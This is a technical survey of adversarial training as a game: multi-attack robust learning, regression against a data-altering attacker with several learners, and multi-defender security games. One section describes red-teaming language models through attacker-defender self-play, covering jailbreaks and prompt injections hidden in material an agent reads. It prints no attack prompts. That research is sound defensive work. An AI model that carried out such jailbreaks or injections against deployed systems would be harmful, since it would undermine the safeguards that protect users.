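Suppose a model has one weight θ, two similar attacks each cause a loss of θ², and a third causes a loss of (θ − 3)².

| Objective | Best θ | Losses under the three attacks | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If the learner drops one of the similar attacks, the best average choice moves to 1.5, while the worst-case choice does not change. The average objective therefore depends on how many near-copies of an attack the learner simulates, so running the same search five times gives its results five times the weight.

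Averaging the losses makes sense if the learner knows how often each attack will occur and weights them accordingly. The problem is then the same as facing one attacker of unknown type, except that the learner trains a single model instead of mixing several. Minimizing the worst-case loss is better against an opponent who can use any of the attacks and wants to do as much damage as possible. Training programs usually pick the worst attack separately for each image, which is stricter than picking one for the whole dataset.

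### Attacks as parties to a bargain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cooperation or Competition*, a 2023 conference paper, compared these objectives by looking at individual training steps. At each step, attack k produces a gradient gₖ, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss under that attack. The learner combines the gradients into one update,

w ← w − η Σₖ βₖ gₖ,

where η is the step size and the shares βₖ are at least zero and add up to 1. The paper treats the attacks as players who bargain over these shares. Averaging gives every attack an equal share. The worst-case rule gives the whole share to the attack with the highest loss. If the same attack gets the whole share at every step, it dominates the game, and the model learns nothing from the others.

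Training one model against several simulated attackers is a game only in a loose sense. The training rule sets each attack's share of the training, and each attack raises the model's loss as far as its size limit allows. The bargaining describes how a learner combines attacks and has little to do with how real attackers with different interests would behave.

The paper considers three attacks on images. The ℓ∞ attack has a limit on the change to any single pixel, the ℓ1 attack on the sum of the sizes of all changes, and the ℓ2 attack on the square root of the sum of their squares. Wang and colleagues proved that the ℓ∞ attack can dominate the training of a simple linear classifier even when its limit looks small, because it can change every feature at once.

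They also proved that domination can stop the training from settling. Suppose a feature averages +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones, and the attack can shift it by 1.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack lowers its average in positive examples to −0.5, so retraining makes the weight negative. The attack then raises that average to 2.5 instead, retraining makes the weight positive again, and the cycle repeats forever. This can happen even with a single attacker, because the cycle arises when the learner refits the model to an outdated attack. A learner who led would foresee that any weight on this feature helps the attacker, and would set the weight to zero.

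Another theorem in the paper is doubtful. It states that in a linear model with smooth, convex losses, the loss under every attack rises over time if one attack dominates. This cannot be true of plain gradient descent on fixed losses, because a step of the size the theorem assumes always lowers the loss whose gradient it follows.

The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, changes the size limits of the three attacks for each batch of training images. It keeps the limit of the attack with the middle-sized gradient and multiplies each of the other two limits by the ratio of its attack's gradient size to the middle one. If the gradients have sizes 6, 3 and 1.5, the limit doubles for the attack with the largest gradient and halves for the attack with the smallest. At first this makes the strongest attack stronger. Wang and colleagues expect the model to learn to resist that attack sooner, so that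 its gradient shrinks and another attack's gradient becomes the largest.

The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly under all three attacks, without and with AdaptiveBudget. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The stepwise method builds one alteration in small steps, each following the attack that raises the loss most.

| Training objective | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
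|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack | 21.2 → 61.3 | 37.6 → 42.9 | 12.2 → 20.6 |
| Worst attack, stepwise | 59.7 → 62.1 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 21.0 → 21.3 |
| Average | 55.4 → 59.2 | 36.6 → 42.5 | 16.1 → 18.9 |

The evaluation generated new attacks against each finished network, so these scores are more informative than a test on saved patterns. AdaptiveBudget improved all nine scores, although the smallest gains could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

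The results only partly fit the theory of domination. With the worst-case objective on MNIST, the network resisted the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks 67% of the time but the ℓ∞ attack only 21% of the time, so training had neglected the attack that dominates in the theorem. Results with averaging also improved on every dataset, although no attack can dominate when all the shares are equal. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps the greater variety of attack sizes during training.

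### Language models with one attacker and one defender

Researchers now train language models in a similar way. One model writes attacks, another tries to resist them, and reinforcement learning updates both according to which one succeeds. The attacks are jailbreaks (prompts meant to draw out harmful answers) or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads during a task).

Most of these games have two players. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), for example, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, provided that a plain refusal scores zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing. The theorem does not guarantee that training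 reaches such an equilibrium.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) has a separate attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does too, and trains them alternately. *MAGIC* (2026) calls its method multi-agent, but it has only one attacker and one defender. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also has two players, and trains a defender that uses software tools.

A single attacker tends to become repetitive. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that late in training, 83% to 88% of one attacker's attempts used the same kind of opening. The share was 80% to 92% when the defender was frozen, so the defender's learning neither caused nor prevented the repetition. However, each defender update was short, and longer ones might have had more effect. Halving the step size reduced the share to between 62% and 77%, but the attacks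 also succeeded much less often. A companion paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), proposes measuring an attacker's variety relative to the same model before training.

Defenders can also forget how to resist earlier attacks. *DACE* (2026) measures forgetting by replaying attacks that worked at an earlier stage. If their success rate has risen from 30% at that stage to 45% now, forgetting is 0.15. The method rewards the attacker for using varied strategies and keeps a pool of old attacks for the defender to train against. The game still has two players, because the stored attacks don't choose strategies.

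### Populations of attackers

The same is true of many games with a "population" of attackers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained a web-browsing agent against every saved version of its attacker, choosing one at random for each episode. Only the newest attacker kept learning, and it played only against the newest agent. The paper correctly calls this a two-player game. Both players lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking anything, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, although the paper describes it that way. Sampling attackers at random amounts to training the agent on its average objective over past attackers.

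Training against the population of attackers helped moderately. Averaged over the test conditions, attacks on the resulting agent succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 15% for an agent trained only against the newest attacker and 19% for the original model. Against the strongest attacker, the rates were 34%, 41% and 55%, respectively. The two trained agents completed the same number of tasks on average, so the extra resistance did not make the agent less useful.

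The earlier *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) combined a population of attacking models by solving a game over which ones to use. This is also a game between two sides, and the attacking side mixes strategies from the population.

### Games with more than two learning models

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several attackers and several defenders at the same time, each with its own model. The defenders work together on a task, such as a mathematics problem, while the attackers try to make the group produce something harmful. The game has more than two players, but it is close to a contest between two teams because all attackers get the same reward for a harmful final output. Their rewards differ only in a small component for correct formatting. Like any attackers who share a goal, they would act as one player if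 they could coordinate perfectly.

The training formula scores each attacker by how far its reward exceeds the attackers' average in the same episode. If two attackers both receive 1 for a successful attack, the average is also 1, so both score 0. Taken literally, the formula would train attackers in formatting but not in attacking, so the actual program probably computes the average differently.

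In tests on three-agent systems, attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time against the trained systems and up to 43% against untrained ones. A separate guard model sometimes worked better than the training, especially with the smaller models. Defenders trained against evolving attackers resisted one kind of attack noticeably better, and two other kinds slightly better, than defenders trained on a fixed set of prompts. Pan and colleagues did not compare several evolving attackers with one, so the results do not show whether the number of attackers mattered.

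Their method grew out of *Evo-MARL* (2025), which trains several defenders jointly against attack prompts that a program mutates and selects. According to Pan and colleagues, these defenders share a single model, so only one defending model learns.

The largest experiment has many defenders instead of many attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained one attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

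Although more than two models learn in this game, it is strategically close to a set of two-player games. In each episode, the attacker knows which defender it faces, can test attacks on it, and tailors the final attack to it. One defender's choices affect another defender only through what the attacker learns from facing both.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train a production model, GPT-5.6. This is again retraining on simulated attacks, but the evaluation was more demanding than Chivukula and Liu's. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also had GPT-Red generate new attacks against the finished model, in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, and these succeeded less than 4% of the time. That figure covers an attacker that responds to the new model, but only one. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds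 of attack that GPT-Red does not generate.

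## Several learners facing one attacker

When an attacker sends the same spam template to many email providers, each provider's choice of filter affects what all of them receive. Tong and colleagues analysed this game for learners that fit linear regressions. They substituted the attacker's best response into the learners' cost functions, then replaced the remaining game among the learners with an approximation that has exactly one equilibrium.

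### The attacker's single response

All n learners train on the same features X and true values y. Learner i chooses a weight vector θᵢ and predicts Xθᵢ. The attacker observes all the models and changes the features to X′, so as to bring every learner's predictions close to its targets z. Its cost is

Σⱼ ‖X′θⱼ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖²,

where λ is the price of altering the data. The attacker alters a share β of the data that the learners meet after training, so learner i's cost is

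β‖X′θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖².

The attacker's best response makes the derivative of its cost zero:

Σⱼ (X′θⱼ − z)θⱼᵀ + λ(X′ − X) = 0.

Collecting the terms in X′ gives

X* = (λX + z Σⱼ θⱼᵀ)(λI + Σⱼ θⱼθⱼᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because λ is positive. The attacker moves data points only in directions that combine the learners' weight vectors, so it never alters a feature to which every learner gives zero weight.

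If all the learners use the same model θ, the attacker's cost is n times

‖X′θ − z‖² + (λ/n)‖X′ − X‖².

The attacker then behaves exactly as if it faced one learner and a penalty of λ/n for altering the data, because it incurs the penalty for each alteration once but benefits from that alteration against all n learners.

Substituting X* into the learners' cost functions leaves the simultaneous game among the learners. Each learner must know β, λ and z, which Tong and colleagues call a strong assumption.

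### The one-feature example with n learners

Take the one-feature example again, with x = 1, y = 1, z = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose the attacker alters all the data. If n learners each use the weight θ, the attacker moves the feature to

x′ = (1 + 2nθ)/(1 + nθ²).

Each learner's loss is (θx′ − 1)². It is zero when θx′ = 1, which simplifies to nθ² + θ − 1 = 0. The positive solution is θ = (√(1 + 4n) − 1)/(2n). No learner can get a loss below zero, so this is an equilibrium.

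| Learners | Loss if all ignore the attacker (θ = 1) | Loss if each plans as if it were the only learner (θ = 0.618) | Equilibrium weight | Altered feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.618 | 1.618 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 3 |

The two-player defence removes almost 90% of the loss with two learners but only a little over half with six, because the attacker then alters the data much more than a learner who ignores the others would expect.

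The equilibrium weights predict clean data poorly. A learner with a weight of 1/3 predicts 1/3 for an unaltered point whose true value is 1, a squared error of 0.444. A single learner with a weight of 0.618 has a squared error of 0.146 on the same point. If the attacker altered only some of the data, the learners would choose larger weights.

The equation nθ² + θ − 1 = 0 also has a negative solution, which is −1 for two learners. If both learners use it, the attacker moves the feature to −1 and both predictions are again exactly right. The exact game therefore has at least two equilibria, unless the learners rule out negative weights. If one learner uses 0.5 and the other uses −1, the attacker moves the feature to 0, both predictions are 0, and each learner has a loss of 1, which is more than if both had ignored the attacker.

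### An approximate game with one equilibrium

The exact costs contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's weights, which makes them hard to minimise. Tong and colleagues replaced learner i's cost with

‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + K Σⱼ (θⱼᵀθᵢ)², where K = (β/λ²)‖z − y‖².

The sum includes j = i. The first term is the error on clean data, and the second is a penalty for exposure to the attack. The penalty is high when learner i's weights are large, or when other learners have large weights in the same or opposite direction. It also grows when the attacker alters more of the data, has more extreme targets or is penalized less for altering data.

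This cost is convex in θᵢ. If the learners choose from the same closed, bounded and convex set of weights, standard results for symmetric games guarantee an equilibrium in which they all choose the same model. Tong and colleagues did not prove that the exact game always has an equilibrium, and other games with several defenders sometimes have none.

They showed that the approximate game has only one equilibrium by using a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965. The gradient of each learner's cost with respect to its own weights is multiplied by a positive constant rᵢ, and J is the matrix of derivatives of these scaled gradients with respect to all the learners' weights. If uᵀJu is positive for every nonzero vector u, whatever models the learners choose, the game has at most one equilibrium. When the constants are equal, this condition is closely related to strong monotonicity and rules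 out a second equilibrium for the same reason.

A reader can check the condition for two learners in the one-feature example, where K = 1. The first learner's gradient is 2(θ₁ − 1) + 4θ₁³ + 2θ₁θ₂², and the second learner's has the same form. With r₁ = r₂ = 1,

uᵀJu = 2(u₁² + u₂²) + 12(θ₁²u₁² + θ₂²u₂²) + 2(θ₂²u₁² + θ₁²u₂²) + 8θ₁θ₂u₁u₂.

Only the last term can be negative, and it is never below −4(θ₁²u₁² + θ₂²u₂²), so the total is at least 2(u₁² + u₂²). The general proof similarly splits J into four parts. The part from the clean-data error is strictly positive if no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the other three parts are never negative.

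### One convex problem for all the learners

Tong and colleagues found the equilibrium from the learners' first-order conditions. A potential function, like the one in the game with two spammers, gives the same result more directly:

Φ = Σᵢ ‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + K [Σᵢ (θᵢᵀθᵢ)² + Σ over pairs i < j of (θᵢᵀθⱼ)²].

When one learner changes its model, Φ and that learner's cost change by the same amount. If all the models are equal, the brackets contain n terms for single learners and n(n − 1)/2 terms for pairs, which makes n(n + 1)/2 copies of (θᵀθ)². Dividing Φ by n leaves the problem that gives the equilibrium:

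minimise over θ:  ‖Xθ − y‖² + (β(n + 1)/(2λ²)) ‖z − y‖² (θᵀθ)².

The problem is convex, and adding learners does not make it harder to solve. Each learner can solve it alone, without seeing the others' models, because it knows they are solving the same problem.

The number of learners appears only in the factor (n + 1)/(2λ²). For a single learner who faces a modification cost of μ, the factor is 1/μ². In the approximate game, n learners therefore choose the same model as one learner who faces a modification cost of

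λ√(2/(n + 1)).

For the five learners in the experiments below, this is 0.58λ. Seven learners act like one learner whose attacker faces half the penalty for altering data.

The result is also a form of ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the ordinary squared error. If the limits on the weights do not bind, setting the derivative to zero gives

(XᵀX + kI)θ = Xᵀy, with k = β(n + 1)‖z − y‖²θᵀθ/λ².

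Ridge regression with a penalty of k satisfies this equation, so the game gives a rule for choosing the penalty's strength but not a new kind of model. In the one-feature example with one learner, k is 0.696 and the weight is 1/(1 + 0.696) = 0.590.

### How good the approximation is

In the one-feature example, the approximate equilibrium weight solves (n + 1)θ³ + θ = 1. The last column gives each learner's true loss if all learners use that weight and the attacker responds.

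| Learners | Exact weight | Approximate weight | Loss at the approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.590 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.199 | 0.407 |

The approximation works well for one or two learners. With six, it still does much better than the two-player defence, which has a loss of 0.337. With a hundred learners, its loss is large because the weights shrink too slowly as the number of learners grows.

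This happens because the approximate cost leaves out part of the learners' combined effect. When the models are accurate on clean data and alterations are expensive, the attack shifts learner i's predictions by about

(z − y) Σⱼ θⱼᵀθᵢ/λ.

With n identical models, the sum has n equal terms, so the squared error grows with n². The approximate cost squares each term before adding them, so it grows only with n. For example, if λ = 100 and six learners all use a weight of 1, the true loss is 0.0032 and the approximate cost is 0.0006.

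The approximation can also misrepresent how learners affect one another. In the approximate game, a learner always does better when another learner shrinks its weights without changing their direction. In the exact game, it can do worse. Suppose two learners ignore the attacker and each use a weight of 1, so each has a loss of 0.444. If the second learner switches to its best response, 0.562, its loss falls to zero, but the first learner's loss rises to 0.610. The attacker needs a larger alteration to bring the second learner's prediction close to 2, and the same alteration affects the first learner.

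For the same reason, the approximate game is a poor guide to responding to a careless first learner. When the first learner uses a weight of 1, the second learner's best response in the approximate game is to cut its weight from 0.537 to 0.424, whereas its exact best response is to raise it from 0.5 to 0.562.

### Errors in the proofs

Two of the paper's proofs contain the same kind of error. The faulty steps appear in both the preprint and the conference proceedings.

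The first error is in Lemma 3, which gives an upper bound on a learner's loss under attack. For a single learner, the bound is

‖X*θ − y‖² ≤ ‖Xθ − y‖² + (1/λ²)‖z − y‖²(θᵀθ)².

In the one-feature example with λ = 10 and θ = 1.1, the attacker moves the feature to 12.2/11.21 = 1.088. The prediction is then 1.197, which makes the left side of the inequality 0.0389. The right side is 0.01 + 0.0146 = 0.0246, so the inequality is false.

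The proof uses the inequality ‖u + v‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which fails when the cross term 2uᵀv is positive. Here u is the model's error on clean data and v measures the attacker's influence. The cross term is positive when the model already errs towards the attacker's target, as in this example, where the clean prediction is 1.1 and the target is 2. Doubling the right side gives a valid bound, ‖u + v‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖². With one learner and an attacker who alters all the data, doubling doesn't change which θ minimises the bound, so the paper's solution still minimises a valid upper bound on the loss.

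The lemma leads to Theorem 2, which states that each learner's true cost is at most its approximate cost plus a constant ε. The theorem still holds because the weights come from a bounded set and both costs are continuous, so the gap between them has a maximum, which can serve as ε. But the same argument works for any continuous approximation, even one that ignores the attacker, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the approximate equilibrium to be close to an exact one.

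Theorem 6 links the equilibrium to robust regression, in which a learner minimises its error under the worst disturbance of the data within some limit. Here the limit grows with the model's weights. Let a = ‖y − Xθ‖ be the size of the error on the clean data and b the largest shift in the predictions that the disturbance can cause. The worst squared error is (a + b)², not a² + b² as Tong and colleagues state, because the worst disturbance pushes the predictions further in the direction in which they are already wrong.

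This changes the solution. In the one-feature example with one learner, a = 1 − θ and b = θ² for weights between 0 and 1. The worst squared error is lowest at θ = 0.5, not at the equilibrium weight of 0.590, so the theorem is false as stated. The practical difference here is small, because the worst squared error is 0.563 at θ = 0.5 and 0.575 at the equilibrium weight.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. Since (a + b)² lies between a² + b² and twice that amount, the equilibrium model's worst squared error is at most twice the lowest possible. The mistakes don't affect the attacker's response, the reduction to a game among the learners, or the proofs that the approximate game has one equilibrium and that solving the convex problem finds it.

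### Experiments with five learners

Tong and colleagues tested the approximate equilibrium on three datasets. They used half of each for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

| Data | What the learners predict | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,599 red wines, 11 features | Quality score from 0 to 10 | Scores about 4 points higher, up to the maximum of 10 |
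| 506 records on Boston housing, 13 features | Median home price | Prices two standard deviations higher |
| 6,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, 10 features | Score from 0 to 10 for how likely the file is to be malicious | Scores for malicious files about 5 points lower |

The ten PDF features are combinations of 135 original ones. For comparison, the team fitted ordinary least squares, ridge regression and lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. They chose the penalties for ridge and lasso by cross-validation. The attacker then computed its best response to the finished models on the test data. This is a more demanding test than reusing saved attacks.

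When the learners knew β, λ and z, the equilibrium model had clearly lower errors under attack than the other three on every dataset. On unaltered PDF data, lasso did better, as expected of a method that does not prepare for an attack.

The team also gave the learners wrong estimates about the attacker. On the wine data, the learners assumed that the attacker altered 80% of the data, while the true share varied, and they underestimated how far the attacker wanted to raise the scores. The equilibrium model still had lower errors than the other methods. On the housing data, it was at least as good as the others whenever there was an attack.

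These results are good evidence that preparing for an attack helps, even with rough estimates. They are weaker evidence that modelling several learners helps, because no competing method prepared for an attacker at all. A natural comparison would be the two-player defence, which is the same formula with n = 1. For five learners, the game multiplies the single-learner penalty term by three, so a single learner who ignored the others but estimated the modification cost as 0.58λ instead of λ would compute the same model. Since the equilibrium model performed well with wrong estimates of λ, the two-player defence might have done nearly as well.

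The comparison with ridge regression is also narrower than it looks, because the equilibrium model is itself a ridge regression. The experiments only compare a penalty set by solving the game with one set by cross-validation. Cross-validation on clean data is designed to find the penalty that gives the best predictions on new clean data, so that penalty need not be strong enough to resist an attack.

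In this light, it is puzzling that ridge regression did worse than ordinary least squares when the attacker altered much of the housing data, while the equilibrium model did at least as well as either. If the team fitted all three models the same way, the error under attack must first rise and then fall as the penalty grows. Tong and colleagues suggest that penalised models can degrade quickly when the penalty is smaller than the attack requires.

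They also advise learners to overestimate the attacker because errors were lower when learners did so, but this evidence is weak. In each chart, the learners' estimates of β and λ stayed fixed while the true attack varied, so the attack was weaker in the cases where they overestimated it. Weaker attacks cause smaller errors whatever the learners believe. A fairer test would keep the attack fixed and vary the estimates.

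All five learners used the same method in every test, so the experiments do not show whether one learner could gain by leaving the equilibrium, or how a careful learner performs alongside careless ones.

### Learners who differ and models that are not linear

Real organisations have different data and different views of the threat, and the approximate game can accommodate some of these differences. Suppose learner i has its own training data Xᵢ and yᵢ and its own penalty factor Kᵢ. Rosen's condition still holds with constants rᵢ proportional to 1/Kᵢ, because these make the penalty terms the same as before. There is still only one equilibrium, but the learners no longer choose the same model. Computing the equilibrium means solving one convex problem for all the models together, so each learner would need to know the others' data, or at least see their models. The approximation may also be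 less reliable here, as the example with the careless neighbour suggests.

Most later work on the regression game has gone back to a single learner. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* compares its two-player defence with ridge regression on medical cost and red wine data, and *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) makes a similar comparison on wine data. The fast exact methods of Wang et al. and Wei et al. also assume a single learner.

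Several learners who agree to share one model can also use these fast methods. An attacker facing n copies of a model behaves as if its modification cost were λ/n, so a two-player solver with that cost finds the best common model exactly. In the one-feature example, this gives 0.5 for two learners and 0.333 for six. The best common model is not necessarily an equilibrium, because one learner may gain by switching to a different model while the others keep to the agreement.

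*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) allows much more varied learners, each with its own loss function and its own data. The data may depend on every learner's model. Examples include colleges whose applicants adapt to all the admission policies, and navigation apps whose combined forecasts change the traffic. The learners' game has a unique Nash equilibrium if it is strongly monotone and the possible models form a closed, bounded and convex set.

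Narang and colleagues also study what happens when each learner keeps retraining on the latest data. They prove that this converges under certain conditions, including limits on how sharply the data change in response to the models. Convergence is very fast in the one-feature example, where six learners that start with a weight of 1 and retrain on each new attack move to 0.538, then 0.367, then 0.335, close to the equilibrium weight of 0.333. The end point is an equilibrium here because every learner's loss is zero. In general, retraining can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, as it did in the example with two attackers.

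In this framework, a fixed rule describes how the data react. An attacker's best response can serve as this rule, but Narang and colleagues do not model the people behind the data as players. They leave to future work a two-level game in which both the learners and these people are players.

In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) study one attacker facing several image classifiers, including nonlinear models such as deep neural networks. They treat this as a two-player zero-sum game in which the attacker picks an alteration and the opponent picks a classifier. If each alteration fools only one classifier, the attacker has to randomise, as the learner did with models A and B. But the same opponent controls all the classifiers, so they do not compete as separate email providers would.

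Gao and colleagues' existence proof for deep networks covers only one learner. No published method appears to extend Tong and colleagues' game to several separate learners with neural networks. Their approach depends on a formula for the attacker's best response, and there is no such formula when the attacker faces several neural networks. Each learner would have to estimate how changing its own network would alter an attack that also depends on the other learners' networks.

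## When several defenders have no equilibrium

In the regression game with several learners, the attacker uses the same alteration against all of them, and a small change in one model changes that alteration only slightly. Many attackers instead choose whom to attack. A ransomware gang, for example, may look for the company with the weakest defences. If that company becomes slightly better protected than its neighbour, the gang switches to the neighbour, and the company's expected loss drops suddenly.

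These jumps make games with several leaders harder to analyse than games with several followers. Followers take the leader's choice as fixed, so their subgame has an equilibrium if their costs are continuous and convex and their choices are bounded. Leaders must anticipate the attacker's reaction, which can make their costs jump even when the attacker's problem is simple.

### Two defenders with one target each

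Suppose two defenders each guard one target and choose its coverage c, the probability that an attack on it would fail. Each defender loses kc for coverage c, and a defender whose target is attacked also has an expected loss of 1 − c. The attacker sees both coverages and attacks the less covered target, or chooses one at random if the coverages are equal.

The two coverages must be equal in equilibrium. If they differed, the attacker would ignore the better-covered target, and that target's defender could save money by covering it slightly less. If both defenders choose the same c below 1, each is attacked with probability ½. Either could then raise its coverage slightly, divert the attacker to the other target and save almost ½(1 − c). The only possible equilibrium is therefore full coverage of both targets.

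A defender who drops from full coverage to c is certain to be attacked, and its expected loss is kc + 1 − c. For k = 0.8, this is 1 − 0.2c, which is at least the 0.8 it loses with full coverage, so neither defender drops. Each therefore loses 0.8, although its expected loss would be only 0.5 if neither had any coverage.

For k = 1.2, full coverage costs 1.2 and no coverage costs at most 1, so the game has no equilibrium. If the defenders take turns responding, each raises its coverage just above the other's until coverage reaches about 0.83, where guarding a target costs as much as losing it. One defender then drops its coverage to zero, the other cuts its own to just above zero, and the cycle repeats.

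The defenders would do better if the attacker had to choose without seeing their coverage. If the attacker picked each target with probability ½, a unit of coverage would save a defender only ½ and cost 0.8 or 1.2, so neither defender would use any. Committing first raises each defender's cost from 0.5 to 0.8 when k = 0.8. Two leaders can thus lose by committing to a strategy of the same kind, which is impossible for a single leader under the optimistic rule.

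### Over-protection

*Multidefender Security Games* analyses the same game with n defenders. An equilibrium exists exactly when full coverage costs no more than the target is worth (k ≤ 1), and every defender then covers its target fully. Full coverage costs the group nk in total, while no coverage would cost it only 1, because the attacker hits only one target. With ten defenders and k = 0.8, the group's total cost is 8 instead of 1. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total, therefore grows in proportion to the number of defenders.

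Equilibria are rarer when each defender has several targets. A defender must then pay to cover all of them, although the attacker will hit at most one. An equilibrium therefore exists only if covering them all costs no more than one target is worth. With k = 0.8, the equilibrium disappears once each defender has a second target.

In a more general version of the game, the price of anarchy stays below a fixed limit if defenders also bear some loss on targets the attacker leaves alone, but the avoidable cost can still grow with the number of defenders. Suppose full coverage costs 1, and a defender loses 1 if the attacker goes elsewhere, 2 if it attacks a covered target and 10 if it attacks an uncovered one. With twenty defenders, the total cost is 41 in equilibrium, when it could be 29. With a hundred, it is 201, when it could be 109. The avoidable cost grows from 12 to 92, and the ratio stays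 below 2 only because the unavoidable losses grow too.

Defenders may also protect too little if a successful attack can spread. The same study simulated networks of 64 connected targets divided among up to 64 defenders. A program let the defenders respond to one another repeatedly from many random starting points and kept the outcome in which they could gain least by deviating. When attacks rarely spread, dividing a network among many defenders led to over-protection. On a grid where attacks spread along each connection with probability 0.1, a single defender would protect no targets, while 64 defenders protected all of them.

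When attacks spread easily, guarding one target also protects its neighbours, so a defender who ignores that benefit to others protects too little. In these cases, an intermediate number of defenders produced the worst results. With 64 defenders, the incentive to push the attacker elsewhere largely offset the under-protection, and the total cost was close to the lowest possible. On three real power networks, over-protection was more common even when failures spread easily, though mainly with many defenders. These outcomes are approximate, and the simulations do not show that an exact equilibrium exists.

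### Incompatible beliefs about ties

Defenders also need to predict which target the attacker will choose when several are equally attractive, and such ties are common. If the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defenders could move some guards there from elsewhere without changing the attacker's choice. They would have reason to keep moving guards until another target became equally attractive.

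Under the optimistic rule, several leaders' predictions can conflict, as they did for the email providers. If both defenders in the example leave their targets uncovered, each expects the attacker to choose the other and sees no reason to buy coverage, although one of them will lose its target. Breaking ties at random, as *Multidefender Security Games* does, gives both defenders the same prediction but does not guarantee an equilibrium, as the case k = 1.2 shows.

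Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, instead use a pessimistic rule, under which each defender expects the attacker to break ties against it. Each defender has a fixed number of guards, can send them to any target and may value the targets differently from the other defenders. In a Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium under this rule, no defender expects to gain by moving its own guards, given that the attacker will respond optimally.

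Even a game with one defender may have no exact equilibrium. A pessimistic defender, like the guard facing two gangs, may be able to get as close as it likes to its best payoff without reaching it.

A natural remedy is to accept an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, in which no defender can gain more than ε by deviating. Gan and colleagues proved that one exists for every ε above zero if all defenders want every attack to fail. In the usual case of their construction, the defenders spread their guards so that all the covered targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and each defender guards the targets it values most first. One defender then withdraws a tiny amount of coverage from one target, so the attacker strictly prefers that target and all the defenders predict the same attack. No defender has spare guards, so a defender can redirect the attacker only by exposing another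 target, and the order of allocation ensures that it values that target at least as much as the one already under attack. The result can fail if some defender wants an attack on another's target to succeed.

Approximate equilibria are less satisfactory when defenders can buy more coverage. In the example with k = 1.2, the best approximate equilibrium has both defenders choosing coverage of 0.83. Each pays 1.083 and could save 0.083 by covering slightly more or not at all. *Multidefender Security Games* gives the smallest possible ε for n defenders as (1 − 1/k)/n. For 20 defenders this is only 0.008, but each pays about 1.01, compared with 0.05 if none had any coverage. An outcome may thus be very wasteful for the group even though no defender can gain much by changing its own coverage.

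### Patrols that cover several targets

Further problems arise when one patrol covers more than one target. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) studies defenders whose patrols cannot stop an attack, only steer it elsewhere. In one example, four targets form a square. Defender 1 divides a patrol between the two rows, and defender 2 divides one between the two columns. Defender 1 would rather see an attack at the top left or bottom right, and defender 2 prefers the other two corners.

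If the attacker heads for the top left, defender 2 patrols the left column, and the attacker moves to the top right. Defender 1 then patrols the top row, and the attacker moves to the bottom right. Defender 2 responds by patrolling the right column, which drives the attacker to the bottom left, and defender 1 then patrols the bottom row, which drives the attacker back to the top left. When every patrol covers its two targets equally, it is still an equilibrium for both defenders to split evenly between their patrols, but only because a defender who deviates creates a tie that goes against that defender. Song and colleagues removed this equilibrium by making each patrol's coverage slightly uneven.

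They also proved that two defenders always have an equilibrium if a patrol may skip targets on its route. In the even version of the example, defender 1 can cover only the top right and bottom left, each half the time, while defender 2 covers only the bottom right. The attacker chooses the top left, which nobody guards. To move the attack to a corner it prefers, defender 2 would have to cover both the top left and the bottom right more than half the time, which it cannot do because those corners are in different columns. Defender 1 would like to move the attack to the bottom right, but defender 2 covers that corner fully.

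### Avoiding the most popular target

Defenders sometimes choose a location instead of a level of protection. Suppose five companies each choose one of three hosting services, and an attacker targets the service with the most companies. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (Harks, Henle et al., 2021) models such choices. Each company loses an amount a for every company on its service, including itself. It loses a further B if its service is the largest, or an equal share of B if several services tie for largest.

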